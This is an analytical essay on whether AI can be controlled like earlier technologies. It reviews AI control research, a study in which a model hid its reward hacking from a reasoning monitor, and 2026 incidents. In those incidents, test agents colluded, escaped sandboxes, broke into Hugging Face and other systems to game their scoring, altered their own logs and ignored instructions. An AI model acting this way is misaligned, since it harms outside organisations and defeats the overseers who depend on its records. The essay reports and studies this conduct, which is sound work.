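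A mother's care is also less automatic than the example suggests. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy showed in *Mother Nature* (1999) that mothers in many societies abandoned newborns when food was short or they had no one to help them. Most mothers do care for their babies, but this follows millions of years in which those who didn't left fewer descendants. Developers would have to get the same result in AI without that history.

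The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and said she wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency. People might live very well under a caring AI, as a loved baby does. But babies grow up and learn to run their own lives, while people looked after by an ever more capable machine could stay dependent on it permanently.

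## Is AI enough like earlier technologies for the same safeguards to work?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can control AI with much the same methods they have used for other technologies. They describe AI as a tool whose effects will come gradually, over decades, and say people can stay in charge of it without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". They don't use "normal" to mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

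### Slow adoption

Researchers develop an AI method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each stage takes time. Factories gained little from electricity for almost forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because owners first had to redesign them around the production line.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people. The software company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow because of failures like this and because regulators can block unsafe products.

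Counts of users can exaggerate how much people rely on AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since. McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of large firms were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that saw any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%.

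### Control without superior intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has misled people. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and say humans get most of theirs from tools and knowledge. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, not with unaided people. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

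Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people often give to charity willingly, so donations don't test their claim. But an AI could gain a lot by persuading people to do things that seem harmless, such as giving it access to one more computer system.

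To control AI, they rely neither on training it to be trustworthy nor on having a person approve everything it does. Someone who has to approve every action soon approves without looking, or loses business to a competitor who skips the step. Engineers already use many methods between these extremes:

- auditors test a system before release and at intervals afterwards;
- monitoring software alerts a person when the system behaves unexpectedly;
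- circuit breakers stop the system when it crosses a safety limit, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash;
- "least privilege" rules give the system access only to what its task requires;
- designers make its actions reversible where they can.

None of these methods requires the operator to be smarter than the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in 2025. They write there that controlling AI without first aligning it with people's intentions "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

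They also want defences outside the AI system. A developer can't easily stop a model from writing a fraudulent email, because the same words could be honest marketing, but email filters and browser warnings can still stop the fraud. Since nobody can foresee every failure, their main policy is resilience, or preparing to limit the damage. They recommend early-warning systems, compulsory accident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because a single faulty model could affect everything built on it. They admit that making AI widely available would make a superintelligence harder to control, if one could exist.

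Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in September 2026 that AI systems are products, which companies should test as toymakers test whether a child could choke on a toy. He considers human extinction from AI about as likely as an alien invasion. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face, which Kaplan blamed on "incompetence and negligence" in the design of the test. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) also concludes that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents.

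Kaplan may be right about the cause, but his explanation isn't very comforting. Good safeguards may protect no one if a leading AI company tests its most dangerous products negligently.

Other critics doubt the comparison with electricity. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that adoption will be slow and that control without alignment is enough. By contrast, the policy writer Dean Ball mostly sides with Narayanan and Kapoor in his 2026 essay *2023*, though he thinks no technology this general is "normal". He rejects the idea that a single AI system could change the world too quickly for people to influence the result, and complains that people worried about AI are often vague about how a superintelligence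 would do what they fear.

### AI can learn to get around safeguards

Unlike the CFCs that governments banned, an AI system can change in response to a safeguard. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model wrote out its reasoning before it acted, and a second model that read this reasoning often found an explicit plan to cheat. When the researchers penalised such plans during training, the model stopped writing them down but still cheated often.

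This doesn't require any wish to deceive. Training reinforces whatever scores well, and hidden cheating scored better than open cheating.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model, and better AI makes deception easier to detect. People have also coped with other adaptive opponents, including burglars, computer hackers and bacteria, by using several defences at once and changing them often. But hackers still break into well-defended companies every year, so this record gives reason to hope for partial control of AI, with regular losses. Safeguards that don't depend on the AI's honesty, such as not connecting it to the internet, are probably the most reliable.

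### Copies share their faults

Kaplan pointed out that the thousand or so agents in the July test were one program running many times at once. He meant this to sound less alarming than a thousand hackers. But a situation that leads one copy to behave badly may lead the others to do so too, whereas human pilots differ from one another and so rarely all make the same mistake at once.

Ordinary software can already cause harm faster than people can stop it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but those computers had already received it. People repaired most of them within days or weeks, so the case also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience.

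Easy copying also weakens the approach that limited the spread of nuclear weapons, which depended on materials that are hard to make. Training a leading AI model takes large numbers of scarce chips, which governments could try to track as they track uranium. But a trained model is a file that someone can steal or publish. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think governments can't stop powerful AI from spreading, because the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. Every copy still needs a computer, so data centre owners can limit how many copies run at once.

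### One technology in every industry

Aviation regulators deal only with aviation, whereas people use AI in almost every industry. Narayanan and Kapoor want each industry's regulators to supervise how AI is used in that industry. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was the most careful of four leading companies and became the most successful. Uber sold its self-driving unit after safety problems, and Cruise lost its licence and closed.

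They admit that this approach has worked badly for social media. After a car crash, people can usually tell which company made the car, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. Leaded petrol caused similar difficulties. Supervision by industry will therefore probably work best for AI that causes obvious accidents, and worst for AI that gradually changes how people think or work.

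Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures. This is a large gap in their case for human control, since armed forces have strong reasons to act faster than their opponents.

### AI that helps build its successors

Unlike nuclear warheads, AI increasingly helps to build better versions of itself. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work, compared with less than 1% in February, though the company used its own models to make the ratings.

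AI agents did less well in an outside test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

If AI takes over more of the work of developing AI, it could improve faster than people can check it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that if AI advances as much as he expects, people cannot treat it as a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to self-improving AI. They also think that most limits on AI's power are external, such as the time a drug trial takes, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. But they concede that self-improving AI would make it more likely that they are wrong to see AI as a normal technology.

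Their reply is more convincing about the economy than about control. An AI company's own engineers can use a new model before hospitals or banks adopt it, so a loss of control could begin inside the company, before slow adoption had protected anyone. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began in an internal test.

### Advantages people never had over lions

People can shape and test AI before they release it, which they could not do with lions, and companies own the computers it runs on. But a model that can detect a test may behave differently when it is not being tested.

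People can also use one AI to guard against another, as Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues showed in *AI Control* (2023). They had GPT-4 solve programming problems and try to slip a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker could use, past their checks. The weaker GPT-3.5, which they assumed was trustworthy, rated how suspicious each solution looked. Trusted people could check only a few solutions, so they checked the most suspicious. In another version, GPT-3.5 rewrote suspicious code before anyone used it. These methods protected much better than simpler ones and kept much of the benefit of GPT-4's greater skill.

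The experiment shows that people can get useful work from an AI that is trying to harm them. But GPT-3.5, which monitored GPT-4, was only one generation behind it, and a monitor much weaker than the AI it watches may miss far more attempts to cause harm.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak claims that detecting bad behaviour matters more than preventing it, and that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, though he says he left out his caveats for readability. Detection is enough only if people can still stop the AI after they notice the problem.

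### Can rules keep up?

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can do. It estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, that range from seconds to many hours. It has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

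A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes about half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), horizons rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later reduced its figures for recent models by up to 20%. Horizons doubled about every seven months over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but about every three months from 2024 onwards. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months.

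If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold (2^4.5) over an 18-month rulemaking process, from 12 hours to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The growth would be only about sixfold if the doubling time were seven months, but about 70-fold at METR's figure of 89 days.

Rules written for a particular model or a fixed list of abilities could therefore be out of date before they take effect. But a 23-fold longer horizon doesn't make AI 23 times as powerful or as hard to control, and the trend may not continue. Some rules, such as a duty to report accidents or to limit an AI's access to other systems, also work at any level of ability.

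The measurements have limits too. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks mostly have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much office work. The horizons are also based on a 50% success rate, which is too low for most jobs. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent may have roughly the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, its chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), where h is its time horizon. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

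Narayanan and Kapoor think this gap between ability and reliability slows adoption. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they have co-written a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy. But an unreliable AI can still be dangerous. A criminal can do great damage with a program that breaks into half the networks it attacks, even though a hospital can't use a program that fails that often.

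### Warning shots or one decisive failure

The speed of AI progress would matter less if people could learn from failures and try again, but people disagree about whether they can. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared Yann LeCun's arguments with those of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The two agree about what AI can do now and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

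LeCun thinks countermeasures have always followed new technologies. He expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AI, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to writing the most complex program ever made without bugs and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more. He argues that people can recover from mistakes in ordinary computer security but not from extinction.

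Zack Korman expects survivable warning shots to come first. He told Shapira that if a company lost control of its AI, someone at another company might notice and raise the alarm. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers have to develop safety methods on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that these methods then have to work the first time on AI that could. They compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but often can't repair after launch. In 1999, NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. NASA could learn from the mistake and send other probes, but humanity couldn't try again after extinction.

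An AI that understood its situation might also behave well until it was strong enough to win. People would then see failures only in weaker systems, and fixing those failures might not make stronger systems safe. But developers will probably build many AI systems of different abilities, and some may act too early and fail. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not wait until nobody could stop them. That is some evidence for Korman's view, though we can learn little from it about more capable systems.

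People also have to respond to a warning. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that an accident is most likely to lead to a ban if it is large, AI clearly caused it, and developers could not easily have avoided it by adjusting the AI. They expect people to blame human error instead, as Kaplan and Higgins did after the July attack. The attack still helped turn existing public anger about data centres into broader support for AI regulation, according to Jordan Schneider's guests on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. But public concern isn't enough by itself, since regulators can still hesitate, as they did after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash.

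Cappelen and colleagues describe how preventing one AI disaster could lead to a worse one. In their example, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, people keep developing AI, and ten years later a stronger system defeats the safeguards and destroys humanity. They suggest that people who want a ban should work harder at using accidents to win support for one. But developers could prevent a disaster and still publish how close it came. Airlines learned a great deal from near misses once pilots could report them safely.

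Korman is probably right that survivable failures will come first, since some already have. But Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a fix for a weak system may not work on a strong one. Such failures help most if people respond by slowing down until they understand the next system, instead of only fixing what went wrong.

### Losing control without a contest

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose control without any single failure. They think economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and all these people can refuse. If AI does most of the work, companies and governments lose much less by ignoring people. A company that refuses to use cheaper AI may lose its customers, so each step toward relying on AI can make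 sense to the people who take it, even if few of them want the result.

Oil states give some idea of what could happen if AI replaces most workers. A government that gets its money from oil depends less on its citizens' taxes, and many such governments give their citizens little say. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. If the comparison holds, people should build strong institutions before AI replaces most workers.

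Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. This will keep people involved only as long as their supervision improves the results. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in chess, a human working with a computer can hardly do better than follow its advice. If more jobs become like chess, companies will have a financial reason to stop asking people to check the AI's work.

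Cappelen and colleagues note that the more deeply people build AI into their lives and economies, the harder it becomes to resist further development. Warning shots would help little here because, as with leaded petrol, there might be no single accident to investigate, and the harm could be widespread before people agreed it was happening.

### Which routes to survival does history support?

Cappelen and colleagues identify four main ways for humanity to survive AI:

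- AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, because the science is too hard;
- people ban research that would make AI that powerful;
- extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity;
- extremely powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people reliably detect it and disable it.

They treat these as layers of protection, so AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance of working, the chance of destruction is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in 10,000. Nobody knows the right numbers, but anyone who thinks the risk is tiny has to be very confident in at least some of the layers.

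History partly supports the idea that technologies stop improving. Airliners today fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, because flying faster costs too much. But AI is still improving quickly, and the scenarios in *AI Survival Stories* cover thousands of years. A technical limit on AI would protect people, but it wouldn't show that they could control AI.

Precedents for a ban include the treaty on CFCs. Cappelen and colleagues mention the Hindenburg fire of 1937, which ended the development of airships, and the Three Mile Island accident, which made it harder to build nuclear reactors in the United States. But aeroplanes were already replacing airships, and American utilities had begun to cancel reactors before the accident because of costs and weak demand for electricity. People keep driving cars even though cars kill more than a million people a year. AI companies also have no obvious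 substitute for more powerful AI, whereas chemical companies had one for CFCs.

We can learn almost nothing from earlier technologies about giving AI safe goals, because bombs and refrigerators have no goals. People have bred friendly animals and trained soldiers to be loyal, but such training has sometimes failed, as when the Mamluks, who were slave soldiers in Egypt, killed their master's heir. Cappelen and colleagues also expect companies to train AI workers to serve one company against its rivals, which could bring those workers into conflict with other people.

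The record most supports detecting and stopping dangerous AI, because people have made aviation and other hazardous technologies safer by monitoring them and correcting faults. Cappelen and colleagues object that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a switch or the person who presses it, so small risks build up over time. Even a 0.1% risk of disaster each year gives a 63% chance of one within a thousand years.

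That calculation assumes that the risk never falls. If the chance of disaster were 10% in the first decade and halved each decade after that, the total would always stay below 20%. The risk of dying on a flight has fallen at about that rate since the 1970s. But AI systems, unlike aircraft, could learn to hide their faults from inspectors. Cappelen and colleagues also expect AI abilities to advance faster than the safeguards at times, and developers to respond to safer AI by building more powerful AI.

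Surviving by one of these routes doesn't always mean keeping control of AI. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as surviving if AI rules politically but leaves people free in their personal lives. In one of their scenarios, AI takes over the Earth and leaves humans to flourish in something like a wildlife refuge.

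## How well have developers kept control of AI systems so far?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also acknowledged that their models entered real computer systems without permission. These incidents provide some evidence of how well developers cope when AI agents go wrong.

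Developers have to notice, stop and correct an agent that goes wrong, and they also have to tell the people affected, who can't protect themselves against an intruder they don't know about. In 2026 developers were better at correcting faults than at noticing them, and they were often slow to tell anyone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it applies to its public models, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck found ways to contact one another and reach the internet, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

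Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on it. But they had misunderstood the scoring, and OpenAI says the attack did not improve their results.

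The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

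OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages. The agents were in contact again by 8 July. The people in charge of the repair had not understood what the other team's observations in May meant.

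Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, while agents were still active inside its network. Its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. By then the attack on Hugging Face was over, partly because many of the test runs had ended.

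OpenAI could have ended the test at any time, but that power was of little use until it understood what its agents were doing, which took 69 days from the first message. During those weeks it could not reliably direct them, so it had lost at least part of its control. Stuart Russell went further in November, saying that "significant loss of control events" were already happening (Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*).

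OpenAI says its current monitoring, which includes checking the reasoning that models write out, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It already had monitors of this kind in July but was not running them on these tests. Its estimate also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined it, though some agents wrote that it was unethical and took no part. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway. This counts against the expectation that AI will behave well once it has learned ordinary human limits.

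### The Medicare portal

The harm in Australia was much smaller, but OpenAI was slower to notice it and to tell the people affected. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no sign that it had read patients' records.

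Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened. It took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

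OpenAI could have told the Australian government about the breach on 1 September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister. The company had already found the breach, but the subject did not come up (Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later admitted to a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have told those affected much sooner. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon also described new measures to prevent a repeat.

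### Incidents at other companies

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during security tests dating back to April. According to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In August Meta confirmed a press report that one of its models had changed another company's internal systems during a test. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* lists Google among the companies that have acknowledged such incidents.

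| Case | Start | Who noticed or disclosed it | Delay | Harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | First message 12 May, break-in 11 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days from the break-in until OpenAI made the connection | Code run on 41 servers, private code and some data taken | Test stopped, main model withdrawn, two-week training pause |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | Up to 55 days to notice, 29 more to report | Non-public files read | Apology, more monitoring, Australian government review |
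| Anthropic models | April | Anthropic disclosed it | Three to four months from the earliest case to disclosure | Three organisations breached | Outside security tests halted, some training paused |
| Meta model | Unclear | A press report, which Meta confirmed | Unclear | Another company's systems changed | Meta blamed an error by an outside tester |
| Google model | Unclear | Google acknowledged it | Unclear | Real systems entered without permission | Google blamed a wrongly configured test |

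OpenAI's agents got around restrictions in July. The other three companies traced their incidents to tests that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. A model told to attack a practice target may be unable to distinguish it from a real one, so these three companies' incidents are better evidence of careless testing than of misalignment.

Careless testing is a less convincing explanation for the incidents Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Its agents sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form after people had told them not to (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*).

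OpenAI kept finding more cases, and by early October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026)). The agents had entered websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission without permission. They had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside websites, and OpenAI could not work out which users to warn (Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*).

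The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found unauthorised test edits by OpenAI's agents, though readers never saw them. The agents also sent its servers millions of requests, which may have contributed to an outage in May (Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026)).

Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. The technology writer Michael Parekh described a sharp increase since the spring, but much of it comes from companies searching their old records. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of data and says the Hugging Face break-in is still the most serious case it has found (Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026)).

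The number of incidents also has to be compared with the number of runs. OpenAI found the Medicare case while reviewing billions of runs. If one run in ten million ended with the agent inside somebody else's computer, a billion runs would produce 100 such cases. A rate of misbehaviour that would be excellent for a human employee can therefore be far too high for AI agents.

### How long the public waits

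Manifold Security has collected 59 publicly reported cases in which AI agents did harm their operators did not intend. The company sells protection against such incidents. The median time from the agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and only 12% named the exact model and version (IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*).

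The true delay is probably longer than 70 days, because the list leaves out incidents that nobody has found or disclosed yet, however long ago they happened. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows by about half in 70 days. By the time outsiders learn what one model did, the developer may well be training a more capable one.

### What happens in tests

Researchers can look for misbehaviour without waiting for an accident. In 122 test runs, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, all of them in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. Because there were so few runs, the true share of runs with such actions under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5% to 14.5%, assuming the runs were independent.

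Test conditions matter even more than the number of runs. After July, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the computers around it. Giving the model the instructions and surrounding software it has in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. A rate measured without these safeguards can therefore greatly exaggerate the danger to ordinary users.

Tests can also make AI look safer than it is. The agents in July achieved things together that none would have managed alone, and a test that runs one agent at a time would not reveal this. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. The institute's figures show that unsanctioned actions happen, but multiplying 8% by the number of AI agents in use would not give a meaningful forecast.

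### Pauses and withheld releases

The best evidence of control is that companies stopped work they valued highly. Right after the break-in, OpenAI suspended research runs in which its leading models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It also shut down the research model behind most of the attack and removed its own researchers' access to it (OpenAI (2026)).

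OpenAI changed its rules too. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive a top-priority alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, the staff on call had let the test continue. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, which is a lot for a company that is short of chips.

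Even under these rules, a response could take an hour, because OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to go out. The agents in July sent more than 500 messages and files an hour on average. OpenAI wants to build systems that shut down the most dangerous activity without waiting for a person.

In September, OpenAI had to pause frontier AI training again after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*) and ended on 1 October. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found ways out that OpenAI had not known about (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses and found no easy way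 for agents to have reached the internet undetected by its monitors.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company found the problem before customers had the model and accepted the loss of sales.

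Anthropic halted its outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. The incident had happened only a few weeks earlier and had harmed nobody. Airlines learned to report near misses of this kind, while officers in charge of nuclear weapons often hid them.

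### Who checks the developers?

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies that caused them. The main exception is METR and Redwood's investigation in July, which was narrow. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They saw more than a thousand full transcripts but did not examine the earlier warnings, the break-in at OpenAI itself or the company's plans for fixing the problem. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say they noted any other important removals.

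Researchers found that agents had altered the record of their own actions in about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. The changes were small and aimed at deceiving the automatic scorer, not people. But investigators depend on the same records, so an agent that can change them can also make itself harder to catch.

In October METR and Redwood reported that a separate pilot review had found several new weaknesses at OpenAI. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

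METR wants independent investigators to find the root cause of such incidents, which could take weeks or months and would require deep access to the company (The Decoder). AI investigators still need the developer's consent for such access, which aviation investigators have by law.

OpenAI staff's dealings with outside reviewers have also caused conflict. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on confidential information. Korbak wrote that he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, an outside reviewer, and that he considered this communication part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or with speaking openly. The three wrote to several of the company's safety oversight groups that its handling of the case had damaged open discussion of risks, and urged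 it to keep its promise to admit outside safety observers (The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*). Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but employees who fear for their jobs will probably tell reviewers less.

In October an Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). It also wanted developers to report incidents promptly and by clear deadlines (UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*).

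A separate government review found that the Medicare breach had broken no current law. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans to create a regulator that can test models and penalise companies, and will consider criminalising the failure to prevent certain harms by AI (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). Until the new law passes, companies can decide for themselves whether to disclose such an incident (Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*). OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting.

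Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September that it was investigating several AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

### Calls for a slower pace

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents behaving like those in July could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage (IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*). He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised to do the same (ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario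 Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026).

Admitting evaluators is also the easiest part, because a company can do it without falling behind, whereas slowing down on its own is much harder. In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Amodei's appeal for coordination is consistent with this policy, but the policy makes Anthropic's restraint depend partly on what its rivals do.

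On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The Associated Press called this an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor could still be useful, though having one did not prevent fraud at Enron. No court can enforce the accord, so the companies face no legal penalty if they ignore what the auditors find.

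### Survivable failures, or oversight falling behind?

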